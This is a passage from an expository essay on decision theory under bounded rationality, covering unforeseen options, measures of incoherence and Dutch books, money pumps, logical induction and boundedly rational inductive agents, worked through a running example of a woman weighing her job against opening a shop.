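A tree can also gain branches that the agent did not foresee, which Hammond calls enlivenment. He gives the example of the grandmaster Vladimir Kramnik, who planned his moves against the chess program Deep Fritz without considering the queen move with which it checkmated him. In the model, the new branch starts partway along an old one. If $\eta$ is the agent's probability of being taken off the expected path, $v$ is the value of continuing as planned and $w$ is her estimate of the value of the new branch, then the value at that point is

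$$(1-\eta)\,v + \eta\,w.$$

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 0.1 chance that something unforeseen will overtake her plans for the shop. The shop is then worth 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1w, which exceeds the 0.6 for her post only if $w$ is above 1.05. An unforeseen turn of events would have to be better on average than a thriving shop. (If surprises could also change the value of her post, she would have to adjust the 0.6 in the same way.)

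Hammond's main result extends his earlier theorems about finite decision trees to trees with new branches and with cuts. In one of those theorems, he assumes that the agent's choices depend only on the set of results available to her, whatever the shape of the tree. Together with a continuity axiom, this implies that she maximises expected utility. Each estimate at a cut lies within the range of her utilities, so it equals the expected utility of some lottery over ordinary consequences. Replacing the cut with that lottery gives an ordinary finite tree, to which the earlier theorems apply.

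The result therefore concerns the consistency of the estimates, not their accuracy. One person can value a cut branch at 0.2 and another at 0.9, and both can satisfy the theorem. Hammond says that full rationality would require some justification for these estimates. Chess programs can improve their estimates by playing out many random continuations from a position and averaging the results. This is possible because the rules of chess specify every legal move, but Ana has no such rules for what might happen to her shop.

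Hammond's model also includes a form of reverse Bayesianism. If the agent supposes that no new branch appears, her probabilities must match those in the original tree. This requirement is weaker than a rule for what to believe after a discovery, and it would not force anyone to change the probability of heads on a fair coin.

### What to do about the unknown

By the earlier formula, Ana's post is ahead of the shop by (1 − ε) × 0.05 + εd, where ε is now the probability of "something else" and d is the post's average lead if that happens. People disagree about what she should do when she has no estimate of d.

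She could treat the unknown as neutral and set $d$ to 0. The post then stays ahead for any ε below 1, so she can decide using only the possibilities she has thought of. This is sensible if surprises are as likely to favour one option as the other, as they might be for two similar jobs. But often one option is more exposed to surprises, like the medicine with no track record, and then neutrality is a substantial assumption that she needs to justify.

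An agent who is cautious about the unknown tends to favour what she already has. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, derives a preference for the status quo by assuming that the agent knows what the status quo will bring and dislikes options whose consequences she cannot fully specify. But agents often don't know what the status quo will bring. Ana's present employer, for example, could also do something she has never thought of.

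A different approach is to keep some flexibility. Suppose Ana can rent a shop for one year or for five, and the shorter lease lowers her utility by 0.02 before counting the benefit of being able to leave. If there is a 0.1 chance that something unforeseen will make her want to leave, and being tied to the shop would lower her utility by 0.3 on average in that case, the shorter lease avoids an expected loss of 0.03 and is worth taking. She needs a rough idea of how often plans change and how much utility she would lose by being tied down, but she doesn't need to know what the surprise will be or whether it will be good or bad overall.

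The forum post *Open-minded updatelessness* applies a similar concern to commitments. Someone playing a board game may commit herself to a plan and then discover a crucial rule that would have led her to choose another. The earlier she commits, the less time she has to discover such things before committing. The post is mainly about advanced AI systems, which might make catastrophic commitments because they had not thought of an important hypothesis. Committing early can also have advantages, so the lost flexibility is a disadvantage to weigh against them and does not rule out every commitment.

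Finally, Ana could accept that she can't rank some options. Karni and Vierø describe a model by Asen Kochov in which an agent who knows that her picture of the world may be incomplete has a set of probability functions instead of one, and revises the set as her picture becomes more precise. We can apply the same idea to $d$. Suppose ε is 0.1 and Ana will say only that $d$ is between −1 and 1. The lead of her post is then between −0.055 and 0.145, so neither option is better throughout the range, and a rule such as maximality permits both. If she can narrow $d$ to between −0.4 and 0.4, the lead is between 0.005 and 0.085, and she should keep her post.

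This approach does not require her to invent a number, but it can leave her without guidance in nearly every important decision, because even a very unlikely surprise could reverse her choice if utilities can differ enough. She would still have to act, and she might still be able to compare taking the one-year lease with taking the five-year one.

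## How much incoherence costs

Ana estimated her probabilities and utilities from many separate answers, and some of those answers may conflict. Finding every conflict could take a long time, so she needs some idea of how much harm a conflict can do.

### What coherence on a finite list guarantees

Suppose an agent names prices $p_1, \dots, p_n$ for gambles $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and will buy or sell each gamble at its price. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, follow de Finetti in calling the prices incoherent if there are numbers $\alpha_i$ such that

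$$\sup_{s} \sum_i \alpha_i\,\big(X_i(s) - p_i\big) < 0.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the number of units of gamble $i$ she buys, or sells if it is negative. The left-hand side is her best total result across all states, so if it is below zero, she loses in every state. If no choice of $\alpha_i$ makes it negative, her prices are coherent, and nobody can make a Dutch book against her with these gambles.

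By de Finetti's fundamental theorem, an agent with coherent prices can always price a further gamble without creating a sure loss, but she may not give such a price when asked. Suppose Ana thinks her new employer will pay her moving costs with probability 0.7 and let her work from home with probability 0.6. To be coherent, her probability of getting both must be between 0.3 and 0.6, but she says 0.2. Someone can then sell her a ticket on each benefit for a total of 1.30 and buy a ticket on both from her for 0.20, where each ticket pays 1 if it wins. She has spent 1.10, and her bets together pay her 1 if she gets at least one benefit and nothing otherwise, so she loses at least 0.10.

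An agent can also be sure to lose money because of how she plans to respond to news, even if her probabilities today are coherent. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) gives an example, adapted here to rain and trains. An agent gives rain a probability of 0.8, and rain with a late train 0.4. Her probability for a late train if it rains should therefore be 0.5, but she plans to make it 0.4. Someone who knows her plan sells her two tickets today. One costs 40 cents and pays $1 if it rains and the train is late, and the other costs 8 cents and pays 40 cents if it stays dry. If it stays dry, she has paid 48 cents and gets 40 back. If it rains, she sells a $1 bet on a late train for 40 cents, which cancels her first ticket. Either way she loses 8 cents. The scheme depends on knowing her plan in advance, so it would not work against someone who planned to follow Bayes' rule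 and then failed to.

Coherence also does not make the numbers accurate. Konek points out in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* that conspiracy theorists and the best forecasters may be equally coherent. If Ana gave her shop a 0.95 chance of thriving and a 0.05 chance of failing, no one could make a Dutch book against her. But if her evidence supports only a 0.55 chance of thriving, she would give up a post worth 0.6 for a shop worth 0.55.

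### Measuring a sure loss

Suppose Ana will pay 0.55 for a ticket that pays 1 if the shop thrives, and 0.55 for one that pays 1 if it fails. She pays 1.10 for the pair and gets 1 back, a sure loss of 0.10. If she bought ten pairs, she would lose 1, but her prices would be no more incoherent. Schervish and colleagues therefore divide the sure loss by a measure of the stakes. Their "rate of incoherence" is the largest value this ratio can reach for any choice of bets.

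The stake in each bet can be measured in three ways, and the stakes can then be combined by adding them or taking the largest. This gives six rates for Ana's prices.

| Stake in one ticket | Amount | Loss divided by total stakes | Loss divided by largest stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most Ana can lose | 0.55 | 0.10/1.10 ≈ 0.09 | 0.10/0.55 ≈ 0.18 |
| The most the other side can lose | 0.45 | 0.10/0.90 ≈ 0.11 | 0.10/0.45 ≈ 0.22 |
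| The number of tickets | 1 | 0.10/2 = 0.05 | 0.10/1 = 0.10 |

All these rates apply when Ana buys equal numbers of the two tickets. If she bought five tickets on thriving and four on failing, she would pay 4.95 and make a small profit if the shop thrived.

None of the measures is best for every purpose. Suppose one person pays 1.01 for a ticket that is certain to pay 1, and another pays 2 for it. If the stake is the most each person can lose, both have a rate of 1, because each is certain to lose that amount. If the stake is the number of tickets, the rates are 0.01 and 1, which better reflect how bad the mistakes are. But then the rate also depends on how much each ticket pays. If Ana's tickets paid 100 and cost 55, her rate would be a hundred times higher, while the rates based on possible losses would stay the same.

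People who never state a probability can also be incoherent. Schervish and colleagues consider a statistician who tests a hypothesis in two experiments of different precision, and always uses the test with a 5% chance of rejecting the hypothesis if it is true. They treat her preference for this test over others as a willingness to bet. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the test is best in one experiment only for someone who starts out 0.76 confident of the hypothesis, and in the other only for someone who starts out 0.67 confident. Trading on this difference gives a rate of up to 0.083, if the stake in each bet is the most she can lose on it and the stakes are added together. A rule of thumb such as "never take a risk of more than 5%" could make Ana's decisions conflict in the same way.

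An incoherent agent can still price a new gamble without becoming more incoherent. The partnership that someone offered Ana would be worth 0.9 if the shop thrived and 0.3 if it failed. If she weights both values by 0.55, she will price it at 0.66. But someone could then sell her the partnership together with tickets on failure, and her rate in the first row of the table would rise from 0.09 to 0.13. By a result of Schervish and colleagues, she can avoid any increase by choosing a price between 0.57 and 0.63, the range given by coherent probabilities of thriving between 0.45 and 0.55. De Bona and Staffel likewise recommend filling any gap in an agent's probabilities with a number that adds no incoherence.

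### Whether a partial repair helps

If each stake is at most 1, De Bona and Staffel explain, the largest sure loss equals the smallest total change that would make the agent's probabilities coherent:

$$I(cr) = \min_{c \text{ coherent}} \sum_i |cr(A_i) - c(A_i)|.$$

This is the absolute, or Manhattan, distance from coherence. Ana's is 0.10, since she could become coherent by lowering each probability by 0.05 or one of them by 0.10. Someone who can never be fully coherent still has a reason to get closer, because shortening this distance reduces the amount others can be sure of taking from her.

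*Settling the Unsettled*, a discussion of Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts*, also lists Euclidean distance, Chebyshev distance and Kullback-Leibler divergence as possible measures. Chebyshev distance is the largest change to any one probability. For Ana it is 0.05, which is also her sure loss per ticket.

A second benefit is accuracy. In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), De Bona and Staffel show that, for suitable pairs of incoherence and inaccuracy measures, certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between an agent's probabilities and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Ana's score is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, whether or not the shop thrives. If she lowers both probabilities to 0.52, it falls to about 0.501, and at 0.50 each it is 0.500. The incoherence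 measure that pairs with the Brier score is Euclidean distance, and moving in a straight line toward the nearest coherent pair of probabilities guarantees the improvement.

The two benefits can favour different repairs. If Ana keeps 0.55 for thriving and lowers failing to 0.45, she removes the sure loss with the same total change. But her Brier score becomes 0.405 if the shop thrives and 0.605 if it fails, so she might be less accurate than before. She should still prefer this repair if the 0.55 for thriving came from careful research and the 0.55 for failing was a hasty guess.

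Konek uses a coin to show how much incoherence matters. Joshua knows that the coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, but he has a credence of 0.2 in heads and also in tails. He must choose between a bet worth 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and one worth −1 on heads and 6 on tails. Given the coin's chances, the first has an expected value of 3.8 and the second 4.6. If he relies on his credence in heads, and sets his probability for tails to one minus that credence, he chooses correctly as long as his credence in heads is below 1/3.

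The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 each. If he moves part of the way there, to 0.34 each, his sure loss per ticket falls from 0.30 to 0.16. But he now chooses the worse bet because of his higher credence in heads, which lowers his expected result by 0.8. Judged by his credence in tails, the worse bet already looked better, and it will continue to unless that credence rises above 2/3. He should instead leave his credence in heads alone and raise his credence in tails towards 0.8.

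Konek concludes that vulnerability to a Dutch book is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. He would measure this with scoring rules like those for accuracy, and argues that if the action-guidance rule and the accuracy rule are similar enough, some way of moving towards coherence is sure to improve both scores. Staffel suggests moving to the nearest coherent credences only for people with no information that favours changing one credence more than another, and Joshua has such information.

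A repair can even increase incoherence. Suppose Ana has also assigned a probability of 0.55 to each of two other claims that are true exactly when the shop thrives. Lowering her probability that the shop fails to 0.45 would make all four probabilities coherent, so her distance from coherence is 0.10. If she instead lowers her probability that it thrives to 0.45, her probabilities for thriving and failing add up to 1, but both now conflict with the two other claims. Her distance from coherence and her largest sure loss both rise to 0.20.

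Learning can have a similar effect. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) points out that Bayes' rule can make an incoherent agent more or less coherent depending on what she happens to observe, even if she reasons in the same way in each case. Ana gives 0.55 to thriving and 0.55 to failing. As before, her probability for good first-month takings is 0.8 if the shop is going to thrive and 0.2 if it is going to fail. She also gives good takings an overall probability of 0.55. After good takings, Bayes' rule gives her 0.80 for thriving and 0.20 for failing, which are coherent. After bad takings, it gives her about 0.24 and 0.98, which add up to 1.22.

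De Bona and Staffel respond by judging her plans for updating before the evidence arrives. A good plan should not increase the sure loss she already faces. In their example, Jane and Clara both give 0.4 to a claim together with B and 0.4 to its negation together with B, but 0.9 to B. If they learn B, Jane plans to give the claim and its negation 0.5 each, while Clara plans to give them 0.3 and 0.7. Both will then be coherent, but only Jane's plan fits the equal weight she gave the two possibilities beforehand. With stakes of at most 1, Jane's plan leaves her largest sure loss at 0.10, while Clara's more than doubles hers.

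### Swaps that lead to something worse

An agent can also end up worse off because she has no preference between some options. Blume and colleagues count Savage, Aumann and Bewley among those who deny that rationality requires her to have one.

Ana has no preference between her present post and the new one, even if her present post comes with an extra day's leave, worth 0.01 to her. Suppose her employer has promised her the extra day. The other firm offers her the new post, and since she does not prefer what she has, she may accept. Before she moves, her old employer offers to take her back without the extra day. She has no preference here either, so she may accept again. She now has her old post without the extra day, which is worse than what she started with.

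If she had been indifferent between the first two options, she would have preferred the new post to her old one without the extra day, and would have refused the second swap. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes representing preferences like hers by a set of utility functions as the dominant approach. Under each function in the set, at least one swap is a mistake. The first lowers her utility if the new post is worth less than 0.61, and the second does if it is worth more than 0.60. But neither swap is a mistake under every function, so a rule applied to each swap separately permits both.

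This resembles a money pump, in which an agent pays for something she could have kept for free. In the standard case, the agent has cyclic preferences and prefers making each trade to refusing it. Ana's preferences permit her trades but don't require them, so she might suffer a loss, but it isn't inevitable. This difference also affects the usual money-pump argument for transitivity. Gustafsson argues in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the argument fails if rational preferences may be incomplete.

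Under one policy, Bewley's inertia, the agent leaves her current option only for one she prefers, so Ana would refuse the first swap. If her preferences are transitive, she never ends up with something worse than she had. But her choice depends on where she starts, since she would keep whichever post she had. Inertia can also make her refuse a better option if she finds complicated options hard to evaluate. According to Valenzuela-Stookey, such an agent should compare the upper bound on her current option with the lower bound on the alternative. If Ana owned the café and could place its value only between 0.3 and 0.7, she would refuse to exchange it for a post worth 0.6, though the café is worth only 0.5.

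She could instead remember what she has given up and refuse anything worse. She could then take the new post, but she couldn't go back to the old one without the extra day. This rule only partly completes her preferences. She acts as if she ranked the new post above the old one without the extra day, but she could still swap back if the employer restored the day. A more serious problem is that two people with the same preferences and the same offer may have to choose differently because of what they once had.

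If Ana knows which offers are coming, she can plan for all of them together. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, proposes looking at the whole decision tree before making the first trade. Ana would then see three possible results and rule out the old post without the extra day. She would have to keep to her plan, which McClennen calls resolute choice. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) regards its psychological feasibility as a fundamental problem, because the agent may later prefer to abandon the plan. This is less of a problem for Ana because she has no preference for making the second swap. The paper's solution treats the agent as a series of selves who cooperate, and a less demanding version aims only to avoid money pumps. But once an earlier plan affects a later choice, the agent cannot solve the tree just by working backwards from the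 end, which makes planning harder for someone with limited time. Remembering what she gave up also protects Ana when she gets an offer she never thought of, which a plan cannot cover.

### Consistency and the choice actually faced

Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, questions whether an agent should want consistency at all. The agent wants to do well in the choice she actually faces. Savage's axioms are about how she would choose from many other sets of options, and obeying them does not show that the option she picks is a good one.

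Manski thinks only two rules deserve universal acceptance. The agent should not choose an option if another is at least as good in every state and better in some. If she uses probabilities, she should also reject an option if another gives her at least as high a chance of exceeding any given level of value, and a higher chance of exceeding some level. Neither rule decides between Ana's present post and the shop, because the post is certain to give her 0.6 but only the shop can give her 1. Manski considers maximising expected utility acceptable, but no more rational than, say, maximising the median result, which would favour the shop because it thrives more than half the time.

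He illustrates the argument with a farmer who has three identical fields. The farmer can plant corn or soy in the first, soy or nothing in the second, and corn or nothing in the third. There are two possible states, and the farmer doesn't know how likely they are. Corn earns 2 per field in one state and loses 1 in the other, while soy does the reverse. The table shows four of the farmer's eight plans.

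| First, second and third field | Profit if corn does well | Profit if soy does well |
|---|---|---|
| Corn, soy, corn | 3 | 0 |
| Corn, nothing, corn | 4 | −2 |
| Soy, soy, nothing | −2 | 4 |
| Corn, soy, nothing | 1 | 1 |

In the last plan, the farmer chooses corn over soy, soy over planting nothing, and planting nothing over corn. These choices are intransitive, but they guarantee a profit of 1, while every transitive plan could earn nothing or lose money. Manski concludes that the farmer can rationally choose this plan.

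However, the farmer is choosing between whole plans, and he can rank those by their lowest profit without a cycle. The cycle appears only if we look at each field separately, which ignores that leaving the third empty appeals to him because of what he plants in the other two. The example gives Ana a reason not to worry if choices she makes together look inconsistent one by one, but no reason to rank complete options in a cycle.

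Manski also dismisses the money pump as a story about a "strangely memoriless and myopic" agent, who pays for three trades in turn without remembering the last or expecting the next. This objection does not apply to every version of the argument. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson defines a money pump as a case in which the agent ends up paying even though she knew in advance what decision problem she faced. Such an agent knows about the later trades, so the dispute is about whether she can make a plan and keep to it.

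A better reply to Manski, which he takes from Savage and Binmore, is that looking for inconsistencies is a way of finding mistakes that might affect the actual choice. Savage wrote that when he noticed a cycle in his own preferences, he felt uncomfortable, and on reflection found that he no longer held at least one of them. Binmore similarly thinks that an agent can use hypothetical choices to work out what she believes. Manski answers that Savage's theory describes someone who already has complete preferences, and that only empirical research could show whether the exercise helps real people. He also assumes that his agent knows what she values and is uncertain only about the world.

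Ana does not know exactly what she values, so that assumption does not fit her. Her three answers about jobs in other cities could not all be right, and one of them might have led her to take the wrong job. Comparing them gave her a reason to reconsider, even though she would never face most of the gambles they were about. But she could still take the wrong job if she made her answers consistent by changing whichever was easiest to change.

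## What an agent can learn to guarantee over many decisions

Ana can find some conflicts among her answers by comparing them. But she would miss others however long she looked, because finding them would take a calculation she cannot carry out.

### Betting on a digit of π

Suppose Ana can choose between a sure payment worth 0.6 and a bet that pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses this choice to show why a real agent needs a theory that doesn't assume logical omniscience. A logically omniscient agent already knows the digit, because it follows from the definition of π, so it bets if the digit is 1 and takes the sure payment if it is 0. Ana can't do this, since probably no one can calculate so remote a digit. It seems sensible for her to treat the digit like a fair coin toss, value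 the bet at 0.5 and take the 0.6.

The rules of probability do not let her do this, and *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why. If the digit is 1, then "the digit is 1" follows from any true statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". A claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so Ana would have to be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Her uncertainty also differs from uncertainty about a coin tossed out of sight, because thinking could in principle settle the digit but will never tell her how the coin landed. Her probability for the digit should therefore change as she thinks.

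A logically omniscient agent knows everything its knowledge implies, and it also satisfies other principles, such as treating logically equivalent claims alike. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) points out that the usual logics of knowledge build in these other principles too. Any solution to the problem of logical omniscience then has to balance how idealised the model is against how much logic its agents can do.

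The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed an early relaxation in 1967. As Garrabrant and colleagues describe such proposals, an agent need not make a claim at least as probable as something that implies it until she has proved the implication. This lets Ana be unsure of the digit, but it doesn't determine what probability she should give it in the meantime. In the same year, Savage suspected that removing logical omniscience from his theory would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

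Lipman keeps expected utility and changes the states. In his example, an agent chooses between $100 and a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and otherwise contains $200. If the digit is not 1, then it is not 1 in any possible state, so Savage's model treats the box as a sure $200 and cannot represent the agent's doubt. Lipman therefore adds impossible states, in which the digit has a different value. Adding every conceivable impossible state would vastly increase the number of acts to compare, so he derives the states from the agent's preferences after she receives various pieces of information. If two logically equivalent pieces of information lead her to different preferences, she has missed the equivalence, and he adds a state in which one is true and the other is not.

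He proves that, under fairly weak conditions, we can represent such an agent as maximising expected utility over the larger set of states. One condition is that if she considers a piece of information A at least as informative as B, and B at least as informative as C, she must also consider A at least as informative as C. He admits that this excludes someone who has time to reason from A to B, or from B to C, but not from A to C. The theorem also only describes the gaps in an agent's reasoning, so it doesn't help Ana decide about the digit.

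### Prices for unproven claims

Garrabrant and colleagues propose logical induction, a method for setting probabilities before there is a proof. They treat the probabilities as prices that a reasoner revises every day. Each sentence in a formal language has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 0.5. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction adds theorems to a list.

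"Logical Induction" defines sensible prices using imaginary traders who can buy and sell shares at the day's prices. A trader's strategy must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time needed to work out its orders for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has never risked more than $50. From then on, every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

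Let $T_i$ be the shares and cash that a trader's orders on day $i$ bring in or pay out, and let $W$ be any way of making the sentences true or false that fits the theorems listed by day $n$. The trader exploits the prices if the possible values of the total holdings,

$$W(T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_n),$$

taken over all days $n$ and all such $W$, have a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy exploits the prices.

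This guarantee is weaker than the rule against Dutch books because it doesn't rule out schemes that would take too long to compute, and it allows an efficient trader to make a sure profit as long as the profit doesn't grow without limit.

Some sentences are about the prices themselves, so it isn't obvious whether any prices could meet even this standard. One such sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Its shares are worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise, so a trader who could react to the exact price would always profit. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require strategies to be continuous, so that orders cannot jump when prices barely change. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm combines the traders' strategies into one, finds prices at which this combined trader would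 make no trades, and includes more traders each day.

"Logical Induction" proves many results by describing a trader who would profit if the result were false. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must settle. In the limit, the prices obey the rules of probability, with theorems at $1 and contradictions at $0.

Prices can reflect a pattern long before anyone proves it. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs. As $n$ grows, the price on day $n$ of "the output for input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" approaches 1, even if running the program would take far more than $n$ days. The prices of the three separate outputs approach a total of 1, even if no one can tell which is right. If no efficient strategy can predict remote decimal digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches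 0.1 for later and later digits. The same theorem gives Ana's 0.5 for binary digits.

### Expectations before the calculation is finished

To compare options, Ana needs expected utilities as well as probabilities. Suppose $X$ is the result of a long calculation of how much a plan is worth to her, and she knows only that it lies between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues define its expected value on day $n$ as

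$$E_n(X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} P_n\!\left(X > \tfrac{i}{n}\right),$$

where $P_n$ is the price on that day. On day 4, this uses four prices. If they are 1 for "$X$ is above 0", 0.8 for "above 1/4", 0.5 for "above 1/2" and 0.1 for "above 3/4", the expectation is 2.4/4 = 0.6.

The formula above is an average of prices, so it always stays between 0 and 1. A more familiar method would divide the range into intervals, multiply the bottom of each one by the probability that $X$ lies in it, and add the results. That sum can exceed 1, the most $X$ could be, if Ana has not yet worked out that $X$ has only one value. For example, she might give a probability of 0.9 to $X$ lying between 1/2 and 3/4, and also 0.9 to its lying between 3/4 and 1. Those two intervals alone would contribute 0.45 + 0.675 = 1.125.

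As $n$ grows, these expectations converge to the average value of $X$ over all consistent ways of making the sentences true or false, weighted by their limiting probabilities. Expectations also become additive in the limit. If one quantity is provably the sum of two others, the difference between its expectation and the sum of theirs shrinks to zero, provided an efficient method can generate the sequence of such quantities. An agent can therefore estimate a plan's utility before it finishes calculating it, which is why logical induction suited Demski as a replacement for Bolker's axioms.

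### Nothing guaranteed on a given day

Changing a reasoner's prices on finitely many days never affects whether they satisfy the logical induction criterion. She could set every price to 0 on day 23 and still be a logical inductor. She could also give "A and B" a probability of 0.12 and B only 0.01 on day 17. Someone could then sell her a ticket on "A and B", buy one on B from her, and be sure of gaining at least 0.11. The finite measures of incoherence would register this guaranteed loss, but the logical induction criterion does not.

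The right probabilities can look wrong for a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where the sentences in each cluster are either all true or all false, depending on a remote digit of π. Someone who can't predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of 0.5. If the tenth cluster is true, she will have given 0.5 to a billion true sentences in a row, and her record will look poor even though she could not have done better.

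The paper describes its algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It acknowledges that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and that the known bounds on how fast the algorithm's probabilities improve are poor. The algorithm also makes no decisions, not even about which questions are worth thinking about.

Adding a rule for decisions is hard because an agent who picks the option with the highest expectation also needs expectations for the options she rejects, and she never sees how those would have turned out. Oesterheld and colleagues report that maximising expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities fails for reasons connected with these counterfactuals. Sometimes choosing at random would help, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require it.

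### Promises and tests

They begin with decisions instead. Their agent faces a series of decisions. In each round, she chooses an option from a finite list and estimates its reward, then receives the actual reward, which is between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a rule that picks an option in each round and predicts its reward. They call this prediction the hypothesis's promise. The agent considers a class of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can evaluate within a certain time.

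They call her a boundedly rational inductive agent if she meets two conditions. One is that she does not overestimate her rewards on average in the long run. If $e_t$ is her estimate in round $t$ and $r_t$ her reward, then

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t) \le 0.$$

The other condition applies to any hypothesis whose promise $h_t$ exceeds her estimate in infinitely many rounds. She must test it again and again by taking the option it picks out. She may keep rejecting it only if its record, the total of $r_t - h_t$ over the tests, falls without limit in the rounds where she rejects it.

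Suppose Ana chooses in every round between a sure payment $x_t$ and a bet on a binary digit of π, with each digit further out than the last. One hypothesis always picks the sure payment and promises exactly $x_t$. Its record stays at 0, so she can reject it only finitely many times. From some round on, her estimates must be at least $x_t$.

Another hypothesis always picks the bet and promises 0.49. If Ana cannot predict the digits, the rounds in which she tests this hypothesis are unrelated to the digits' values, so the bet pays 0.5 on average in those rounds. The hypothesis's record then rises without limit, so her estimates must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same argument works for any promise below 1/2.

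Her estimates must be high, but she also must not overestimate, so her rewards must average at least as much as the larger of $x_t$ and 1/2. She can achieve this only by taking the sure payment when it is above 1/2 and betting when it is below, except in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. If the sure payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, she earns 0.55 on average, compared with 0.5 from always betting and 0.45 from always taking the sure payment.

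Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can go wrong if it ignores promises and follows whichever hypothesis has earned the most. Suppose Ana receives whatever number she picks, and rounds alternate between poor ones, which offer 0.2 and 0.4, and rich ones, which offer 0.6 and 0.9. A sensible rule picks the largest number, while a foolish rule picks the smallest number above 1/2, or the largest number if none is above 1/2. If she tests the sensible rule only in poor rounds and the foolish one only in rich rounds, the sensible rule earns 0.4 each time and the foolish one earns 0.6, so she follows the foolish one. Promises prevent this mistake, because the sensible rule can promise 0.4 in poor rounds and 0.9 in rich ones and pass every test. Ana then has to estimate that she will receive 0.9 in rich rounds, which is an overestimate unless she picks the 0.9.

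An agent can meet both conditions by running an auction. Each hypothesis has an account, and its bid is its promise or its balance, whichever is lower. She takes the option with the highest bid and uses that bid as her estimate. She then deducts the bid from the hypothesis's account and adds the reward. Every account also gets a small allowance that shrinks each round but whose total grows without limit, so even a hypothesis with a poor record keeps being tested, though more and more rarely. In one version, the first hypothesis on her list receives $1/t$ in round $t$, which comes to about 14.4 over a million rounds. If its option always gave a reward of 0 and it had to beat a rival bid of 0.5 each time, it would win fewer than 30 of those rounds.

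The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses she considers. If they had as much time as she did, one of them could compute what she was about to choose, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for it. She would never choose the option it recommended, so she would never test it, which would violate the condition on testing.

### An offer that defeats omniscience

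Logical omniscience can be contradictory as well as unrealistic. Oesterheld and colleagues show this with an adversarial offer to an agent that is a computer program. The program can take a sure 1/2 or a gamble that pays 1 if the program takes the sure 1/2 when run on this same problem, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the program is deterministic, knows everything that follows from its own code, and always takes the better option. If it is going to take the sure 1/2, it knows the gamble is worth 1, so it takes the gamble. If it is going to take the gamble, it knows the gamble is worth 0, so it takes the sure 1/2. Both cases are contradictory, so no such program can exist. The example is artificial, but the same kind of problem can arise when two players each reason about what the other will do.

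An inductive agent who faces a series of these offers learns to take the sure payment in all but a vanishing share of rounds. A hypothesis that picks the sure payment and promises 1/2 is always right, so her estimates and her average reward must eventually be at least 1/2, and the gamble pays 0 whenever she takes it. The gamble would have paid 1 whenever she declined it, but her criterion counts only the rewards she receives.

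Many theories of repeated choice instead require an agent's average regret, or shortfall from the best option, to shrink to zero. With the adversarial offer, she can meet this standard only if she chooses at random and the offer doesn't depend on the result.

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a case in which minimising regret seems a bad aim. An agent takes option A with probability $p$. The value of A is $1/4 + p/2$, and B is always worth $p/4$ more than A. An agent who is certain to take A gets 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, because B would have been worth 1. An agent who is certain to take B has no regret but gets only 1/4. The example won't persuade everyone, since many decision theorists would take B because it is never worth less than A. Inductive agents generally choose in line with Jeffrey's theory in such problems, because they learn from what happens when they take each option.

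### Payments, lotteries and games

The argument about sure payments extends to options with a guaranteed minimum. Suppose that in each round the agent can efficiently identify an option that pays at least $L_t$ whenever she takes it, and can efficiently calculate $L_t$. Her long-run average reward is then at least the average of $L_t$. For example, if Ana could turn down every trade in a series and keep 0.6 each time, no one could go on taking money from her at a steady rate.

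However, the guarantee covers only her average. She could get 0.1 instead of 0.6 in every round whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). After a million rounds she would have lost 500 in total but only 0.0005 per round, and her total loss would keep growing without limit.

A similar theorem covers lotteries. If one option's rewards are independent random draws, and the agent can efficiently identify the option and calculate the mean of each draw, then with probability 1 her long-run average reward is at least the average of those means. The theorem also holds for rewards that only seem random, such as digits of π, as long as no method within her computing power can pick out in advance a series of rounds in which the average would be different.

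An agent who chooses between lotteries therefore learns to value them at their expected reward, without obeying any preference axioms. But the rewards in this theory are already numbers, so Ana would still have to elicit her utilities before she could use the theory. If caution had distorted those utilities, she would learn to maximise the average of the wrong numbers. Her estimates also need not be coherent with each other, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could ensure that they are.

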